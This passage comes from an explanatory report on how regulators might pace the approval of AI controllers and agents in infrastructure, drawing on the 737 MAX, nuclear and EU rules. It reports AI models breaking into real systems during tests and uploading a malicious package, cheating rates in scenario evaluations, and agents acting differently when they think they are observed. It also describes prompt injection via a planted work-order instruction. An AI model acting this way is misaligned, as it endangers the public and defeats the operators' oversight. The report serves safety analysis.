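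Before the second crash, the FAA said it lacked the data to justify a grounding. If it meant that there had been too few crashes, its position was reasonable. Airliners worldwide were having about one fatal crash per 2.5 million flights, and the MAX made roughly 500,000 flights before it was grounded. At the average rate, an aircraft model would have at least one crash in 250,000 flights about 10 per cent of the time, so a single crash in that many flights is weak evidence of a defect. The chance of two or more crashes in 500,000 flights is below 2 per cent.

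But in December the FAA had much better evidence than a count. It knew that one failed sensor could set off MCAS repeatedly, and its estimate of 15 crashes over 45 years averages one every three years. HSToday reports that the inspector general found the agency's response consistent with its usual procedures for assessing risk after an accident. If so, those procedures too readily allowed planes to keep flying with a known fault.

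### What changed afterwards

The FAA (2021) review of the 737 MAX's return to service lists MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and its repeated commands as the first two safety issues. The revised MCAS compares both sensors, activates only once each time the angle of attack gets too high, and leaves pilots enough control to overcome it. The FAA also required simulator training, an expense Boeing had tried to spare its customers. It cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, after a 20-month grounding.

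Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law on 27 December 2020, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. The act requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA. The agency must check assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates work on critical design features, and it must approve each employee who acts on its behalf. The act also required new airliners to have a modern system for alerting crews after a two-year deadline. In 2022 Congress exempted two further versions of the MAX, provided Boeing made other safety improvements.

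The FAA's Changed Product Rule requires a manufacturer to reassess the parts of an aircraft that a change affects, but not the rest. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that this works for separate changes but does not adequately cover their combined effects. The Department of Transportation's inspector general made 14 recommendations in 2021 and still lists two as open, including one to update this rule. A learned controller that receives small updates every year would raise the problem of combined effects more often.

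### What a withdrawal plan needs

It is easier to agree on triggers before approval, when nobody has yet come to depend on the controller. For the water tank, they might be:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| Six near misses in three months | Tighter limits on the valve |
| Four demands on the float switch in a year | Advice only |
| The monitor or fallback fails a test | Controller off until repaired |
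| An assumption in the safety case turns out to be false | Controller off until someone has reviewed the case |

The last trigger does not depend on counting failures, and it would have applied to the MAX after the first crash. The plan should also name a person who can act on a trigger without asking the manager responsible for production.

Caution costs less when regulators can reduce a system's authority in steps. If the distillation column that saves $500,000 a year went back to manual control, the company would lose about $1,400 a day. The FAA had no similarly cheap option with the MAX, which needed MCAS to meet the rules on handling near a stall. Removing MCAS's authority therefore meant grounding the aircraft, which cost Boeing around $20 billion.

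The fallback has to work in the conditions a failing controller creates. The Ethiopian Airlines crew cut power to the stabiliser motor, as the FAA's directive advised, but could not move the stabiliser with the hand wheel, probably because the air loads were too great at that speed. A company should therefore test its fallback from a bad starting state, and repeat the test whenever the plant changes.

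Operators lose skills they don't use, so the plan has to schedule regular shifts in which they work without the learned controller. It also has to cover withdrawing the controller from every site at once, because a fault in a frozen model is present in every copy. Suppose a company finds such a fault while running 20 unattended microreactors with one person on duty monitoring them remotely. Putting one operator at each site around the clock would take 100 full-time employees, and the company may have only a dozen or so.

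If the company shuts the reactors down instead, it loses about 3,000 megawatt-hours a day, worth roughly $480,000 at $160 per megawatt-hour. Management would then have a strong reason to argue that the fault is minor. Regulators should therefore require the company to state before approval whether it will keep enough operators under contract or accept the shutdown. If a remote town relies on one of the reactors for heat, the plan also needs to include a backup boiler with enough fuel on site.

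## Setting the pace for advanced AI in critical infrastructure

Unlike the learned controllers described so far, which each do one job, a general-purpose model can do many because its developers train it on a wide range of text and other data rather than on data from one plant. The best-known examples are large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Infrastructure companies use them mainly to find and summarise documents, but governments and technology companies are also working on AI that would run reactors.

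### Assistants that read documents

US nuclear plants have quickly adopted document assistants. Nearly all of the country's 94 reactors were offered AI tools in 2026 and most accepted, according to an October 2026 IEEE Spectrum article quoted at length in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). The plants keep records of everything from cracked pavement to reactor faults, and the tools help staff find how similar problems were solved before.

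The start-up Atomic Canyon developed one of these tools, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), with three industry organisations. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) describes its two parts, a "knowledge assistant" and an "operating experience assistant". Plants tried them for six months before the August launch, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*. IEEE Spectrum found that NIVA and models from another supplier, Nuclearn, give their output to people and have no part in operating the plants.

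People may act on a document assistant's mistakes, even though the assistant cannot move a valve itself. If staff at each of the 94 reactors asked it 50 questions a day and 1 per cent of the answers were wrong, they would receive 47 wrong answers a day across the fleet. A second person who checks the work should catch most of them, unless that person relies on the same assistant.

The next tools will be used closer to plant operations. Atomic Canyon is developing a module that helps engineers diagnose equipment faults, and Nuclear Engineering International reported plans for a restricted pilot in late 2026. At Argonne National Laboratory, engineers combined PRO-AID, a diagnostic tool, with generative AI that explains faults to operators, according to Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems*. Both tools only advise, but an operator facing an alarm has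 less time to check a diagnosis than an engineer has to check a document.

Trey Lauderdale, Atomic Canyon's chief executive, does not expect AI to make operating decisions at nuclear plants in the short or long term, according to IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI* (2026), a Chinese summary of the IEEE Spectrum article.

### Plans to give AI control

An agent is software that uses a model to choose and carry out a series of actions, such as running programs or sending messages. On a plant's control network, it could also change an operating target or start a pump.

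China has the most ambitious published plan. In July 2026 the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented an AI system for its Accelerator-Driven Advanced Nuclear Energy System (ADANES). *Can an AI Black Box Be Trusted to Run a Nuclear Reactor?* (Zaremba, 2026) lists the system's five layers: shared data, models of the physics, control of physical systems, coordination of agents, and "continuous evolution". The system is still a plan, and no working reactor is known to use it.

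The core of an accelerator-driven reactor cannot sustain a chain reaction without a particle beam, which would help a safety case. A simple switch could cut the beam and stop the reaction whatever the AI did, although the fuel would still need cooling. The "continuous evolution" layer would make approval harder, because evidence about one version of the AI might not apply to the next.

The US Department of Energy has similar ambitions. Its $60 million partnership with Microsoft includes work on automating reactor control (Larson, 2026, *Microsoft's $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center*). 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms* (2025) reported that Bahran, a department official, presented plans for AI-controlled plants at an International Atomic Energy Agency symposium on 3 December 2025. Bahran estimated that people would intervene in less than 5 per cent of normal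 operations. A critic quoted in the same article called the claims dangerous.

The 5 per cent figure is of little use for judging the AI's authority. If it refers to time, it equals 438 hours a year, while the microreactor cost model, which included no general-purpose AI, assumed only 96 hours of intervention. A reviewer would need to know which actions the AI could take and what would stop a bad one.

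Public examples of general-purpose models with control over a power grid or water network are hard to find. In 2025, California's grid operator announced a pilot of another document assistant, a generative AI tool that reads outage reports for its engineers. Some local industrial controllers do run small, narrow models trained to balance loads or hold equipment in a known safe state, according to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. CISA places language models mostly on business networks, where they may work on data exported from the plant.

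### What the cyber agencies advise

CISA wrote this guidance with eight other agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance is entirely voluntary and covers operational technology, meaning the computers and devices that monitor or move physical equipment.

The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They advise companies to consider first whether an established technology would do the job. If companies do use AI, the agencies recommend limiting its active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, and setting thresholds at which the plant goes back to conventional systems. Where possible, they say, the plant should send data to the AI without giving it a permanent connection back in.

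The last piece of advice works well for an assistant, but an agent that controls equipment needs a way to send commands in. The company therefore has to secure that path separately.

The guidance is weaker on human oversight. It warns that problems may escalate before operators notice them, and that operators may lose the skills to run equipment manually, but it still relies heavily on a person in the loop. It sets no test of whether that person can catch a bad command in time. It also recommends continually updating models with new plant data, which may keep them accurate but makes it harder to build up evidence about any one version.

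### The EU AI Act's infrastructure category

The EU AI Act places extra duties on "high-risk" systems, including some in critical infrastructure. These duties were set to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law delayed them until 2 December 2027, as the law firm Lewis Silkin explains in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

The category is narrow. Another law firm's summary of the European Commission's draft guidelines, McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), gives three conditions that must all hold:

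- The AI is a safety component.
- It helps to run road traffic, essential digital services, or a network that delivers water, gas, heat or power.
- The government has designated the company using it as a critical entity.

An AI pressure sensor in a water monitoring system and a model that checks grid data for signs of instability would both count. A model that forecasts electricity demand to optimise the grid would not, as long as separate equipment handles safety.

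The water tank's controller is a harder case. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that AI intended solely for automation or performance optimisation has no safety function. But according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, the Commission recognises that an AI system can also be a safety component because its failure would endanger people or property. The float switch makes that danger less likely at the tank, so the company could argue that its controller is not a safety component, even if the controller triggered the switch 30 times as often as the old one.

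The start date also creates an incentive to install systems early. McCann FitzGerald notes that high-risk systems already in use before 2 December 2027 are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly. Those used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A company that updates its model every two months will need to know when an update counts as a significant change.

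### Which approval conditions carry over

Regulators could approve a narrow learned controller if it has a small set of actions, independent protection, a frozen version and a declared operating domain, and if somebody outside the company can refuse permission. Suppose the water company replaces the tank's controller with a general-purpose agent that also reads work orders, schedules pumps and sends messages to staff.

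An agent can be limited to a small set of actions, but only if equipment enforces the limit. The company could install a gateway that passes 20 commands from the agent to the plant and rejects everything else. Testing each command once would not be enough, because 20 commands can form about 10 trillion different sequences of ten. The gateway therefore also needs fixed limits on the physical result, such as how fast the pumps may speed up. These limits make the agent much easier to approve, but they also remove much of the flexibility that made it attractive.

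Written instructions are a poor substitute for a gateway. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

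The incidents show that an agent's real authority depends on what it can reach. But the models were supposed to attack something, so the incidents don't establish how often an agent scheduling pumps at a waterworks would attack it. Anthropic was also judging its own models. RT's *AI giants probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026), a Russian state outlet's account of an Axios report, says OpenAI and Google disclosed similar cases. The figure of tens of thousands comes from unnamed sources and includes exercises meant to provoke bad behaviour, so it can't be used as a failure rate.

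Gray Swan, a company that sells AI security, reports in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026) how often AI models cheated across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 per cent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. If an agent carried out 100 tasks a day at the waterworks and cheated at these rates, the best of the three would cheat about 290 times a year and the worst about 23,000 times. If one in 100 of those instances triggered the float switch, the switch would face about 3 demands a year with the best model and about 230 with the worst.

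Cheating rates on routine tasks at a waterworks could be much lower or higher than in Gray Swan's scenarios, and most cheating might be harmless. An agent might, for example, mark an inspection report as complete without reading it. But models differ so much that a reviewer should never accept evidence about "AI agents" in general.

Independent protection carries over best, because a float switch works the same way whatever controls the valve. But the agent must not have access to it. In 2017, attackers got into the programmable safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia through its computer network. An agent on the same network as the protection system could in principle do the same, so a simple switch with its own wiring matters more for an agent than it did for the narrow controller.

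Some infrastructure also has no safe state that a protection system can force it into. In August 2003, alarm software failed in an Ohio control room, and operators did not realise for over an hour that their part of the grid was in trouble. Protective relays then disconnected one line after another, which prevented damage to the lines, but about 50 million people lost power. The reviewer of an agent running a grid would have to ask what keeps the supply on as well as what protects the equipment.

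A company can freeze an agent if it controls the model or has a contract that fixes the version. It must also freeze the agent's instructions, its tools and any memory it keeps between tasks, since changing any of these can alter the agent's behaviour. A frozen agent is still less repeatable than the tank's frozen network, because developers usually build some randomness into language models.

Rabanser and colleagues measured an agent's consistency by running each task several times and calculating (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. One that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.64, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. They combined this score with other measures, such as how well an agent handles reworded instructions and failing tools. Across 15 models released over 24 months, reliability improved only slightly,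 while accuracy rose much more. Newer models may do better, but a reviewer should ask for the results of repeated runs rather than accept an average success rate.

The operating domain is the hardest part to carry over. The tank's domain was a range of production, which a flow meter can check. An agent that reads work orders takes sentences as input, and nobody can list every sentence it has shown it can handle. The company can still specify the physical conditions under which the agent may operate, such as normal pressure and no active alarms, and have separate equipment disconnect it when they no longer hold. The company should not let the agent decide when to disconnect, given how the models in Anthropic's incidents treated evidence about where they were.

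A regulator's power to block an AI system depends more on the industry than on the technology. The NRC can refuse a licence amendment, but a US process plant can often approve its own controller, and the cyber agencies' guidance does not give anyone the power to block a system. Even under the EU's high-risk category, suppliers of infrastructure AI generally assess their own compliance, though authorities can act against an unsafe system later. General-purpose models are harder to regulate because the regulator's powers usually apply to the company that runs the plant, while the AI developer decides when to change or retire the model.

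### A pacing example

Suppose the water company wants to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that its agent fails less than once a year at each site. By the 3/n rule, it needs three site-years without a failure, which ten similar sites would accumulate in 3.6 months. But if a new model version resets the count every two months, ten sites accumulate only 1.7 site-years before each reset, and the company would need 18 sites to reach three.

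| Target for each site | Failure-free unit-years | Time at ten sites | Sites needed if versions change every two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 failure a year | 3 | 3.6 months | 18 |
| Less than 1 in 10 years | 30 | 3 years | 180 |
| Less than 1 in 100 years | 300 | 30 years | 1,800 |

Even 18 sites would be only just enough, because the company would finish testing each version on the day its replacement arrived, so it would always be running a version it had not yet shown to be good enough. With 36 sites, it would have the evidence after one month and could rely on it for the second month.

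A cheaper solution is to skip versions. If the company with ten sites adopted one version a year, it would test that version for 3.6 months and then run it for the remaining 8.4 months with the evidence already collected. The company would then set the pace of updates instead of the AI developer.

A company that skips versions also misses improvements. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent of Gray Swan's runs, against 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, although the two may differ in more than age. Urgent security fixes can't wait a year, so the company should be able to hand control to the PID loop while it tests a fix.

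A good agent can also fail the trial by bad luck. An agent that fails once every two years on average meets the target, but has only a 22 per cent chance of completing three unit-years without a failure, compared with 90 per cent for one that fails once every 30 years. Companies that want to pass at the first attempt therefore need agents much better than the target.

Starting at every site at once makes the trial more dangerous. If a new version fails once a month at each site, 18 sites will have about 18 failures in the first month, while a single site will have about one. But a month at a single site uses half the time before the next version arrives. Frequent updates therefore push the company either to test at many sites at once or to give up on getting enough evidence.

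The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in the trial as in later service. Unlike a PID loop, an agent reads text about its situation and may behave differently depending on whether it concludes that the situation is real. Ordinary shifts are therefore better evidence than announced tests, and failure-free hours in a simulator should count separately.

If the new version after a small update sends the same commands as the old one in thousands of recorded situations, some of the old evidence is probably still relevant, so restarting from zero may seem too strict. But two versions of an agent are harder to compare than two versions of the tank's network, where engineers can subtract one valve position from another. Both versions of the agent may send the same first command and then follow different plans, so the company has to compare whole sequences of commands and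 their effects on the plant.

### The case for moving faster

People make serious mistakes too. In May 2000, contaminated drinking water in Walkerton, Ontario, killed seven people and made about 2,300 ill. For years, operators there had recorded chlorine readings they had not taken. An AI system with access to the instruments would not skip chlorine checks out of boredom, and it could compare far more records than an operator can.

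However, the public inquiry found that continuous chlorine and turbidity monitors would have prevented the outbreak, and these monitors don't need AI. The case for a general-purpose AI agent is stronger where ordinary automation cannot do the job, for example when a fault shows up only in a combination of sensor readings and old maintenance notes. Even then, the agent can alert someone without controlling the pumps.

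Staff shortages are another reason to hurry. Lauderdale told Axios that the nuclear industry cannot meet its growth goals without generative AI to expand what its workforce can do. Lauderdale sells such tools, but the shortage is real, and the tools can save a lot of time. In a US Department of Energy test, a tool from Everstar wrote a 208-page chapter of a licence application in about a day, work that would normally take a team four to six weeks, according to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026). An expert reviewer judged the chapter comparable to a first draft.

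If that team had five people, the tool replaced 100 to 150 working days of drafting, worth about $80,000 to $120,000 at the labour cost in the microreactor estimate. Someone still has to check the 208 pages, but the company gets this saving without giving the AI any control over a reactor. A shortage of engineers is therefore a good reason to adopt assistants quickly, but a weaker reason to let AI control equipment.

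Machines also find defects that people miss, as the railroads' lasers did. Here too, the benefit comes first from adding a machine and letting people act on what it finds.

The best argument for speed is that waiting allows avoidable errors if the agent is safer than the present arrangement. Suppose a company with 18 sites tests an agent at ten of them for 3.6 months and leaves the other eight unchanged. Operators make one serious error per site every ten years, and a good agent would halve that. If the agent is good, waiting allows about 0.12 avoidable errors at the eight sites. If the agent is bad and fails three times a year at each site, giving it immediate control of those eight would cause about 7 failures in the same period. If errors and failures are equally harmful, waiting is better unless the company is more than 98 per cent sure at the outset that the agent is good.

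A company can reasonably adopt advanced AI with less evidence if its present operation is very dangerous or if safeguards would make the AI's failures nearly harmless.

### The case for moving slower

A general-purpose model could spread the same fault across whole industries. CNSC, ONR and NRC worried about one AI failure affecting several reactor sites, but the same language model might also run refineries, waterworks and parts of the grid. Even if every protection system worked, a fault that appeared at 1,000 plants on the same day would shut them all down at once.

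Companies could reduce this risk by using different suppliers and updating at different times. That would help with a bad update, but less with a weakness that language models share because developers train them on much of the same text.

Attackers are a second reason for caution. CISA and its partners warn about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads. A contractor's work order, for example, might contain a sentence telling the agent to open a valve. The tank's learned controller is not vulnerable to this because it reads only numbers, although an attacker could still falsify its sensor readings. A gateway with fixed limits would block the most dangerous commands, but an attacker could still make the agent issue permitted commands when they would do the most harm.

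A quick decision may also be hard to reverse once a company has dismissed its operators. Advocates of speed can reasonably answer that companies should expand an agent's authority in steps and keep staff on until there is enough evidence. But the company then pays for both the agent and the staff, and many business plans depend on avoiding that expense.

Opponents of rapid deployment also ask too much if they demand proof that an agent will never fail, because no operator, PID loop or float switch meets that standard. It would be more useful to ask for a stated failure rate, a count of how often the protection system is called on to act, and a date for deciding whether the trial has succeeded.

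### Where the nuclear and aviation comparisons break down

Experience from reactors and aircraft may not transfer to general-purpose AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology, many of them about weapons and international agreements. Critics of the comparison point out that AI has uses across the economy, is hard to detect, comes largely from private companies and develops quickly and unpredictably.

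The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) knows where all 94 US reactors are and can send an inspector to each. Nobody has a comparable list of waterworks that have connected an AI agent to their pumps, and a contractor could make such a connection in an afternoon. A licensing system like the NRC's would first need a rule requiring waterworks to report these connections.

Aviation's safety methods depend on designs staying in use for years. Boeing's 737 dates from the 1960s, and airlines collect millions of flight hours on each generation before the next one replaces it. Aviation authorities can ground a type after two crashes because every aircraft of that type shares a design. If an AI model version is replaced after two months, investigators may not have explained its first failure by then.

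Neither industry's history is a simple case for caution. Slow licensing was one of several reasons US utilities built few reactors after the 1980s, and coal plants supplied some of the electricity instead. Their air pollution killed far more people than American reactor accidents did. A regulator who counts only a new technology's accidents will miss the deaths caused by whatever is used in its place.

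Hatz argues that comparing AI with nuclear technology can be useful even where the two differ, because working out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is informative. Stafford and colleagues (2022), whose work is included in the review, model competition between developers and find that investment in safety can increase risk if it encourages them to deploy less mature systems sooner. A plant manager could make the same mistake by treating a reliable float switch as a reason to connect an untested agent.
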